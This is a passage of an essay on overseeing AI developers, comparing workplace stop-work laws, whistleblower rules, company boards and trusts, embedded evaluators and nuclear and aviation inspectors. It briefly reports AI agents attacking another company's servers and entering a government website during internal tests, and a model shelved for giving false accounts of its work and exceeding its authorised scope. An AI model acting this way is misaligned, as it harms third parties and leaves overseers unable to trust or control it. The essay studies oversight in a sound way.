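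The Australian rule is more cautious. Section 85 of the Tasmanian Government's *Work Health and Safety Act 2012*, which follows the national model, lets a representative direct workers in her group to stop work if she has a "reasonable concern" about a serious risk from "an immediate or imminent exposure to a hazard". She must first consult the business and try to resolve the matter. Unions Tasmania's *Right to cease or refuse unsafe work* explains that she can stop the work first, and consult as soon as practicable afterwards, if the risk is too serious and immediate for prior consultation to be reasonable. A worker, a representative or the business can then ask the regulator to send an inspector. Queensland normally also requires a written notice, according to WorkSafe Queensland's *Ceasing unsafe work*.

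An Australian representative cannot order dangerous work to stop until she has completed an accredited five-day course or its equivalent, according to the regulator SafeWork NSW. The federal Act (Australian Government, 2024) requires her employer to train her. The training requirement seems sensible, since an untrained representative may well misjudge a hazard, but it means that a newly elected representative can see a danger and be unable to order a stop. An employer who is slow to arrange the course prolongs that gap. In the meantime, each worker can still refuse dangerous work herself.

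### Mistakes, misuse and reprisals

The Swedish Act frees a safety representative from liability for any loss that a stop causes, because a representative who had to pay for lost production would hardly ever stop anything. It also forbids anyone to hinder her work or give her worse conditions because of her role. When her term ends, she must get the job conditions she would have had if she had never served. An employer who breaks these rules owes her compensation, which can cover more than financial loss.

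In Australia, the Queensland Government's *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* (2011) protects a safety representative from personal liability for what she does in good faith, such as stopping a saw she wrongly believes is dangerous. But a court or tribunal can disqualify her if she uses her powers for an improper purpose, such as stopping the saw to win an argument about pay. In Sweden, the main check on misuse is that the union can replace her. This probably works well against a representative whom her colleagues find unreasonable, and less well against one who misuses the power in a way they like.

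Legal protection has not made the job attractive. For the authority's 2024 report, a research company ran six focus groups with 54 people from unions and employers' organisations. Participants from LO, the confederation of mostly blue-collar unions, mentioned fear of falling out with managers and colleagues. They also said that others may see representatives as troublemakers, which worries people without permanent jobs. The white-collar groups complained of too little time, training and authority, though employers thought that most representatives had enough time. A ban on reprisals does not remove any of these problems. The organisations chose their own participants, so the focus groups can't show how common the problems are.

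Keeping experienced representatives is also hard. Sweden had a national register of representatives until 2008, and annual turnover among those listed was 40 to 45%. The number of representatives in LO's unions fell by about 15% between 2012 and 2020.

### Do they make work safer?

Swedish statistics on stops are a poor guide to this. Employers don't have to report a stop they accept, so any official count leaves out the cases in which the danger was so obvious that nobody argued. The share of stops that inspectors uphold leaves out the same cases. If inspectors lifted half of the disputed stops, representatives might be careless, or employers might be conceding all the clear cases and disputing only the doubtful ones. A count also leaves out the times when a manager fixed a dangerous saw because he knew the representative could stop work on it.

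Better evidence comes from comparing injury rates. Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl (1995) used a 1990 national survey of British workplaces to compare manufacturing plants with different safety arrangements. In some plants management decided everything alone, while others had a joint committee of managers and employees, with unions choosing all, some or none of the employee members. Allowing for other differences between the plants, those where unions chose all of the employee members had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees, roughly half the rate at plants where management decided alone.

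Theo Nichols, David Walters and Ali Tasiran reanalysed the same survey in 2007 and found the evidence less clear-cut than people had claimed, because the results depended on how researchers grouped the arrangements and which statistical model they used. They still concluded that plants did better with a committee that had at least some union-chosen members than with management acting alone. The direction of the effect therefore looks fairly solid, but the figure of 5.7 is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

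Even the direction of the apparent effect could be misleading. Firms that take safety seriously may be more willing to have committees, which would make committees look more useful than they are. But workers tend to demand committees in dangerous plants, and plants with active unions may record more of their injuries, both of which would hide a benefit.

British safety representatives could inspect, ask questions and obtain information, but they had no legal power to order work to stop. Any benefit these studies found therefore came from watching and arguing. This is encouraging for anyone who wants elected watchers at an AI company but can't get them the power to stop work, though the studies leave the value of that power largely unmeasured.

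### Reaching workplaces that have no one

Small firms often have nobody willing to take the role. In Sweden, if a workplace has no safety committee, a union with at least one member there can appoint a regional safety representative from outside, with the same rights as an internal one. OSHwiki reports that more than 1,500 of them covered about 160,000 small workplaces. In 2003 they visited about 65,000, far more than the state inspectors did. The unions and the government each paid about half the cost.

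An outside safety representative has a legal right to enter a workplace, see documents and stop work without the employer's invitation. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had none of these rights. She is also less exposed to pressure from the employer than an internal representative, since the firm can't hold back her promotion. But she rarely visits most workplaces, so she may not be there when somebody removes a machine's safety guard.

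### What would carry over to an AI developer

Employees of an AI developer are well placed to see danger early. At OpenAI, one team saw the agents' message board in late May 2026, and others later dealt with the network scan and the crashed server. If everyone had known to report such events to a representative with a right to information, that representative might have connected them and objected when the tests restarted.

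But she could not have stopped them under the Swedish rule, because it applies only to danger to the life or health of an employee or a temporary worker in the business. OpenAI's agents threatened another company's servers.

Some other countries go further. In New Zealand, a trained representative can direct a worker to stop if the work would expose that worker "or any other person" to a serious risk, according to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Who can cease work?*. The equivalent rule in Victoria, Australia, covers an immediate threat to the health or safety of "anyone". OHS Reps' *Part 7, Division 8* explains that the employer and the representative can order the stop together, or either can order it alone if they disagree. These laws therefore already let employees stop work to protect strangers. Both rules are limited to health and safety, so they might cover an agent that cancels a hospital's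 insulin orders, but probably not one that steals passwords.

A second problem is that stopping the workers may not stop the danger. In Australia, section 85 lets a representative direct workers to stop work. This is enough at a sawmill, because the saw is harmless once everyone has walked away from it. An AI agent keeps running after its engineers have gone home, and sending them home might make matters worse. An AI version of this power would have to suspend the work itself, as Sweden's does, and define that work as the agents' runs, including every copy.

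Somebody must also settle the dispute. An inspector can see whether a saw has its guard, but judging whether a training run is dangerous may require reading thousands of pages of records, and METR has said that a proper investigation of an incident could take weeks or months. A halt of that length would cost a developer far more than an idle saw costs a mill, and few legislatures would let one employee impose it. A more realistic rule might let the representative stop a run for two or three days, after which a regulator would have to extend the halt or lift it. If the regulator had no technical staff to make that decision, the halt would expire.

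The deeper difficulty is that she doesn't represent most of the people at risk. Sawmill workers choose someone to protect their own safety, so they have good reason to choose well and to complain if she is lazy. The people an AI agent may harm are mostly customers, patients or users of other companies' websites, who have no vote. The employees vote, and many of them own shares in the company. An employee with shares worth $2 million loses $100,000 if a delayed launch lowers the company's value by 5%, so even a conscientious employee may prefer a representative who seldom halts work.

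Shares can also discourage employees from speaking plainly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, under terms that put shares they had already earned at risk. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms after the press reported them. But employees who read the terms could not have known that the company would never take their shares.

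Barring the representative herself from holding shares could reduce the conflict. So could having an outside organisation appoint her, as Swedish unions do for small firms. But those unions have members at the workplaces they send people into, and it is hard to name an organisation with similar ties to everyone an AI agent might harm.

### Protection for AI employees who speak up

Most public proposals for AI staff have been about letting them give warnings. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and for a promise not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed. They did not ask for a right to halt work. Legislators have since taken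 up part of the request.

| Rule | Who can use it | What it offers | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's Work Environment Act | Safety representatives | An answer from the employer, or failing that a decision by the authority | Yes, until the authority decides |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Protection from retaliation; at large developers, an anonymous internal channel with monthly updates | No |
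| The EU's AI Act, with its whistleblower directive | People who learn of breaches of the Act through their work | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous channel to the European AI Office | No |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill of May 2025 | Employees and contractors, current or former | Protection from retaliation, with reinstatement and double back pay | No |

California's law bars developers from using contracts to silence the staff it covers, and large developers must pass the concerns they receive to their officers and directors at least every quarter. But the law covers only staff whose job involves these risks. An engineer who finds agents trading messages on a server she maintains may not qualify, although she would be a valuable witness.

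The threshold is high too. Unless the employee is reporting a breach of the law itself, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In late May 2026, it would have been difficult to argue that a message board posed such a danger. The federal bill would cover more people and a wider range of dangers, since it includes a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

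Even apart from the power to stop work, all three AI rules are weaker than the Swedish one. A Swedish representative whose employer ignores her can require the authority to consider an order. A Californian employee can report to the state attorney general without losing her job, but the law doesn't require the attorney general to decide whether the run should continue, and the developer can keep it going in the meantime. The easiest improvement would be to set a deadline for an official decision on her report. The agent would still keep running until the decision came, so a deadline would help with a risk that builds up over weeks, such as the one at OpenAI in May and June, but very little with an attack that lasts a weekend.

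## Boards and trusts meant to restrain AI companies

Unlike its employees, an AI company's board of directors can cancel a product, close a project or dismiss the chief executive without outside approval. But shareholders normally elect the directors and can replace them, which gives directors a strong reason to protect profits. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to weaken that incentive by giving people with no financial stake in the company a large say over who runs it.

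### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI started as a charity and in 2019 created a company that could take investors' money. The charity's board controlled the company and had no duty to make a profit. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Altman returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, from venture capitalists and from employees who owned valuable shares. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Only one of the original directors kept a seat.

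The directors had the duty to oversee Altman and the authority to remove him, but they depended largely on him for information. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and former directors testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that Altman had misled them. Much of the board's evidence against him came from Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, and Mira Murati, the technology chief. By Monday both had signed a staff letter demanding that Altman return and the board resign.

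The outside directors had other jobs, no investigators or press office of their own, and no permanent successor to Altman ready. They made Murati interim chief executive on Friday and replaced her on Sunday. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the next board found that the directors had acted within their powers, but hastily, without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side.

The directors never gave the public an example of what Altman had concealed. They may have had decent reasons, such as legal advice or a wish to protect the people who had come to them. But employees who might have accepted a specific charge had only a vague one to judge, and Altman was popular. The law firm concluded that a loss of trust, rather than worries about product safety, had led to the dismissal. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, think safety was apparently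 at least part of the motive. The two explanations overlap, since a board that can't believe what the chief executive tells it can't oversee safety either.

The outside directors were personally independent, but OpenAI depended on employees who had a financial interest in the outcome. They were expecting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Microsoft offered to hire anyone who left. A director might have been willing to let OpenAI collapse for the sake of its mission, but its employees would then have carried on the same work at Microsoft, under a board that answered to shareholders. The threat to leave therefore removed the directors' main reason to stand by the dismissal.

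### A committee with a veto

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Gioino reports that OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and that the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions.

These powers rest partly on promises OpenAI made to two attorneys general. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, and both states supervise charities, so either could have gone to court to block the change. OpenAI agreed that on safety and security questions the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit a release, the committee may require safeguards, including a halt to the release.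 Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must stay off the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. OpenAI also promised that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, would not sit on the company's board, and that it would give Delaware advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

This is a better design than the one that failed in 2023. The committee's chair has a right to information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's candour, and he can delay a release, which is less drastic than removing the chief executive. Staff who would resign over the loss of a popular boss may grumble about a release that slips by a month, but they will probably stay. The attorneys general also act as an outside forum for the Foundation, in Mark Bovens's sense, and can take it to court.

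Yet nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. A director who has approved a launch plan for the company is unlikely to review it impartially for the Foundation. Most of the directors who dismissed Altman have left. Gioino writes that Altman selected the current board, which is slightly too simple, since the departing directors negotiated over the first new members in 2023. The outside forum may also weaken. If investors dislike the structure when OpenAI tries to go public, Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

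The veto may also come too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and entered an Australian government website during internal work, so blocking every public release in 2026 would have prevented neither incident. The undertakings let the committee oversee model development at OpenAI and demand safeguards during it, but they explicitly provide only for halting releases.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

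On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had deceived more than its predecessor. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

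Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. Rai attributes it to OpenAI as a whole, and OpenAI has not publicly said whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered the halt, approved it or only heard about it afterwards. The company was just as vague about who had ordered its training pauses.

The committee may not have needed to act. If safety staff knew that it would probably refuse the model, they had a reason to stop the launch themselves, and a veto that works this way leaves no trace. Altman or the safety staff might also have shelved the model without any committee. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so they can't judge how much confidence to place in the committee. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to wait until safeguards were in place, but he declined to say whether it had ever stopped one, because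 its proceedings were confidential.

Some confidentiality is reasonable, since a detailed account of a model's flaws could help people exploit them. But OpenAI could disclose whether the committee reviewed each major model, and with what result, without describing any flaws.

The decision does show that somebody inside OpenAI could accept a commercial cost, because the announcement came just before the company's annual developer conference. But the decision covered only the release. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high standard for models that reach users, which suggests that a model that falls short may still be acceptable for use inside the company.

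### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses company directors but has no veto. The trust ideally has five trustees, none of whom holds a financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board picked the first five in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and vote on their own successors, though Anthropic has since said that they consult the company first.

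Anthropic's trust gets its power from a single special share, which earns no money and has no vote on ordinary matters. In 2023 the share let the trust elect one of five directors, and Anthropic planned for that to grow to a majority within four years. According to Reuters reporting carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing gives the trust the right to elect and remove a majority of the board.

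NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To remove him, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace those directors with people who would agree. That is slower than the OpenAI board's vote in November 2023, but it forces the trustees to convince more people first, which might have helped OpenAI's directors. During the weekend of OpenAI's crisis, Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, assured worried investors that the same could not happen at Anthropic. But Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she could imagine such a crisis there. Her caution seems justified, since Anthropic's staff could also leave with a dismissed chief executive.

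Trustees advise the board and the leadership, and are entitled to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy also required executives to send the trust their decision to release a model, and the report on the model's dangerous abilities, before releasing it. The trustees could object, but the policy did not require their agreement.

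It is also unclear how well they could judge such a report. Paul Christiano, the only technical AI safety researcher among the first five trustees, left in 2024 to join the US government's AI safety institute. The two directors on the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience running large organisations, and Narasimhan knows a heavily regulated and dangerous business well. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has a point when he writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

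### Who can overrule the trustees

Anthropic calls the trust an experiment and included a way to undo it. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority rises as the trust gains power. The trust's lawyers, in the Harvard Law School Forum's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), describe this as a failsafe that protects stockholders against the trustees.

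*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the filing, objected that Anthropic had published too little for anyone to know whether the trust could do something stockholders disliked. Fried and Reiter noted in May 2026 that the full terms were still not public. They nevertheless like the failsafe, which they call a "kill switch", because they think trustees who know investors can remove their powers will avoid extreme decisions. They accept that the failsafe also makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

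Under the October filing, however, the seven founders who direct a company called Founder LLC will have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, no matter how many shares Anthropic sells. Investors will therefore have a minority of those votes. According to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, any four of the seven can decide how to cast the founders' votes. The founders will therefore control the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz reads the filing as also allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

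If he is right, the people best placed to disable the trust include the executives it is supposed to restrain. Investors would then be a smaller threat to the trust than OpenAI's investors were to its board. But Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, are two of the seven, and a trustee who wanted to replace him would need to know how the other five would vote. Daniela Amodei also helps nominate directors as a member of the board's nominations committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors there, but KSL reports that it exempts Anthropic because the trust, which is independent of management, controls the board.

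The founders might use their votes well. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and they may be more willing than a pension fund to give up profit for safety. But the arrangement depends on the judgement of these seven people, and an independent trust was supposed to avoid that dependence.

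### The bodies compared

| | Whom it represents | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Humanity, under the charity's mission | Mostly what executives told it | Anything in law, including the chief executive's employment | Formally the directors themselves; in practice staff and investors forced most of them out |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The public, through the Foundation's mission | Safety information that the company's directors receive, through its chair | The release of a model | The Foundation's board |
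| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The public and stockholders, whose interests it must see balanced | Notice of certain major changes, and what the company shares | Nothing directly; it can replace a majority of the directors | Fellow trustees, at the yearly vote; a stockholder supermajority can change the trust itself |

The people these bodies act for did not authorise them and cannot remove them. A Swedish sawmill worker, by contrast, can at least complain to the union that appointed her safety representative.

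### What they can do that a regulator can't

The main argument for these bodies is that they already exist and are well informed. Australia's promised AI law will not reach its parliament until 2027, whereas OpenAI's committee could block a release this week. Anthropic argues that AI may do great harm to people who have no contract with the company, and that laws and social norms have not yet adapted. Fried and Reiter, who are sceptical of such bodies, agree that governments have limited ability to regulate a technology that changes this quickly.

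Inside knowledge is also an advantage. Only OpenAI could run the tests that revealed the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, and nobody outside the company had bought the model. A regulator that had to wait for complaints would have learned of the faults after the launch.

A board is more useful months before an emergency than during one. OpenAI's on-call responders were slow to stop the tests on 19 July, and a committee of part-time directors would hardly have been faster. In advance, a board could sign the duty officer's letter of delegation, insist that staff practise halting a run, and require its own consent before dangerous tests restart. None of these steps needs a new law or a rewritten charter. They would also reduce the risk of another staff revolt like the one in 2023, because staff are more likely to accept a rule they have practised than a surprise decision.

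### Too weak, or too strong?

Most critics expect these bodies to do too little. The company needs investors, its employees own shares, and overseers who block a profitable product make everyone around them poorer. Fried and Reiter add a less familiar worry, that overseers can do too much. They call overseers "agents without principals" because overseers answer only to themselves. They argue that such people may hurt both investors and their own cause.

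Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the firm that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold Unilever investments worth almost $1 billion in total. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli firm the permanent right to sell the ice cream there, against the directors' wishes. Gioino puts the fall in Unilever's market value over the following months at $20 billion or more, but an unpopular bid for another company's consumer business also hurt the shares, so the dispute can't explain the whole fall.

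Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted, but he stayed and most of them left, followed later by several safety-minded researchers. This description is fair, but it doesn't show that safety would have fared better without the board, because OpenAI might then have taken the same course sooner. In 2025, the attorneys general could demand a safety committee with a veto only because the charity still controlled the company. Two failures are also a small sample. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

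In both cases, the overseers had real legal power, but someone else controlled what the business needed to run. Unilever could hand over the rights to the ice cream, and OpenAI's staff could leave for Microsoft. To withstand that kind of pressure, a trust needs to know in advance which employees would stay and who would keep the computers running.

Letting trustees choose one another is easier to defend in practice than on principle. A public vote for Anthropic's trustees would be absurd, and trustees whom a president could replace might protect the public less well. Judges are often unelected too, but elected officials usually appoint them, and judges must publish reasons for their decisions. A company could let a university or a consumer organisation nominate one of its trustees, and the trustees could publish a yearly account of what they asked for and whether they got it. Neither step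 would make the trustees elected representatives, but outsiders would have some basis for judging them.

Competition limits even a well-informed oversight body that is willing to act. If OpenAI's committee blocks a dangerous but profitable product, a company without such a committee may sell it instead. Fried and Reiter therefore expect little benefit from guardians at only one or two firms. They are too pessimistic about accidents, because a company that halts its own misbehaving agent prevents harm whatever its rivals sell. Their argument is more convincing for long delays, which customers can avoid by switching to a competitor. In September 2026, six technology companies promised board committees in a voluntary White House accord, which would reduce the difference in oversight between firms if the committees had a real veto.

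## Outside evaluators placed inside AI companies

A board can use its powers only if it knows what is happening inside the company, and in 2023 OpenAI's directors relied mostly on executives to tell them. A board could also learn this from an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer and has continuing access to its models and staff.

### The promise of September 2026

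On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He publicly committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check that the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models during and after training. Amodei mainly wanted a means of verification, because if AI companies ever agree to slow down, each will want evidence that the others are keeping to the deal.

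Sam Altman endorsed the idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Both companies also promised outside auditors or evaluators in the White House accord they signed later that month.

Observing, reporting and stopping are separate powers. An evaluator who reads a training log is observing. She can report if she may tell the public or a regulator what she read, and she can stop the training only if it cannot go ahead without her agreement. Amodei's list of tasks covers observing and reporting. He added that companies should take enough time to make their models safe "and for third party evaluators to confirm this", which would amount to a power to stop if a company promised not to go ahead without the confirmation.

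### Six people at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, the non-profit whose staff had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

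METR still has no access to customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The last exclusion could matter a great deal after an incident, because METR might be unable to read an investigation Anthropic's lawyers ran under privilege.

Under the publishing terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted material. These terms took some bargaining. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

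SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing only one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Another evaluator, the AI business Faculty, is paid by Anthropic and owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer. That seems right, since a harsh report from Faculty could lead Accenture to lose a valuable partner.

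METR takes no payment for such work, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR has also criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

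SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw. He also argues that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

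The May review is decent evidence so far against the worry about friendship. The worry about size is harder to answer. When METR and Redwood Research studied the Hugging Face attack, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Six people at Anthropic will presumably have to rely on AI agents in the same way.

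### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, according to its post *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert human control. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which makes tools for studying a model's internal workings, will help monitor training, mostly for OpenAI's researchers.

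These are useful projects that no law required, but they fall well short of what Altman promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish which requests OpenAI refused. But it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and both the Australian break-in and the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's internal work.

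Evaluators also have limited contact with staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

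If the team that saw the agents' message board in May wrote about it on Slack, an evaluator with Slack access could have read what they wrote. An evaluator who had access only to a list of approved contacts and a few selected models would probably not have heard of the board.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, identifies a larger gap: none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was the first task on Amodei's list. The assessors will study how models behave, but most of the unanswered questions about the summer concern people, such as who approved restarting the tests on 7 July.

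Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't judge who is right, but researchers who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator now have a strong reason to say little.

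Transluce's published terms don't give it the power to delay anything. However, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's charity, and can take complaints there directly. The committee can block a model's release, though not its use inside OpenAI, and an alarming report could lead it to do so.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where regulators place supervisors among a bank's employees. Those supervisors work for an agency with legal power over the bank, while METR is not backed by such an agency. Nuclear power is a clear example of government supervisors working inside companies.

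The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s, and extended the programme to every plant after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each plant typically has at least two inspectors, who are federal employees and work there full time, watching the control room, reading maintenance records and inspecting the equipment.

A regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the plant to give the inspectors a rent-free office and, once they have passed the usual security and radiation checks, "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. A separate rule forbids the company from punishing workers for taking safety concerns to the NRC, so a welder worried about a pipe can go straight to the inspector.

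An NRC inspector can normally spend no more than seven years at one plant. The limit gives her time to learn how the plant works but makes her less likely to see its managers as her real colleagues. The NRC also bars its staff from owning shares in the companies that run reactors. Industry fees fund most of the agency, but a plant that dislikes an inspector's report can't withhold her salary.

The inspector has no general power to order a reactor to shut down. If she sees something dangerous, she can raise it with the control room at once and call her regional office or the NRC's operations centre, which is staffed day and night. The NRC can then fine the company or order it to change or suspend its operations, with immediate effect if necessary.

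The agency doesn't always use that power well. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, because they suspected cracks in parts that pass through the reactor's lid. The company objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay partly to spare the company financial loss. Congress's audit office later found that the NRC, which had inspectors at the plant throughout, should have spotted or prevented the corrosion.

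### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Aviation uses a different arrangement. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new aircraft designs, has long delegated some of the work to private engineers. It used to appoint many of them individually, and they reported to the agency. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit of its own employees who were authorised to act for the FAA, and Boeing's managers selected and supervised them. About 1,500 people worked in the unit, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw it.

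The FAA has good reasons to delegate checks to Boeing's engineers. They know the aircraft better than anyone in government, the agency could never hire enough people to check every part, and flying became much safer during the decades when delegation grew. The weakness is that Boeing pays these engineers even when they are in effect working for the FAA.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In each case, false readings from a single sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee investigated and published its final report in September 2020. Some Boeing employees were authorised to act for the FAA, an arrangement the committee described as "conflicted representation". It documented several occasions on which these employees had not passed on what they knew.

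In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the authorised employees knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA. Boeing also learned in 2017 that a warning light meant to show when two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. At least one authorised employee knew, but the FAA heard about it only after the first crash.

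The committee also obtained a survey that Boeing had conducted among these employees in November 2016, while it was still seeking approval for the MAX. Of those surveyed, 39% reported perceiving potential "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences if they reported it. The first figure doesn't show how many employees gave in to pressure and approved something unsound. The second is arguably worse, because the FAA relied on these employees to report problems.

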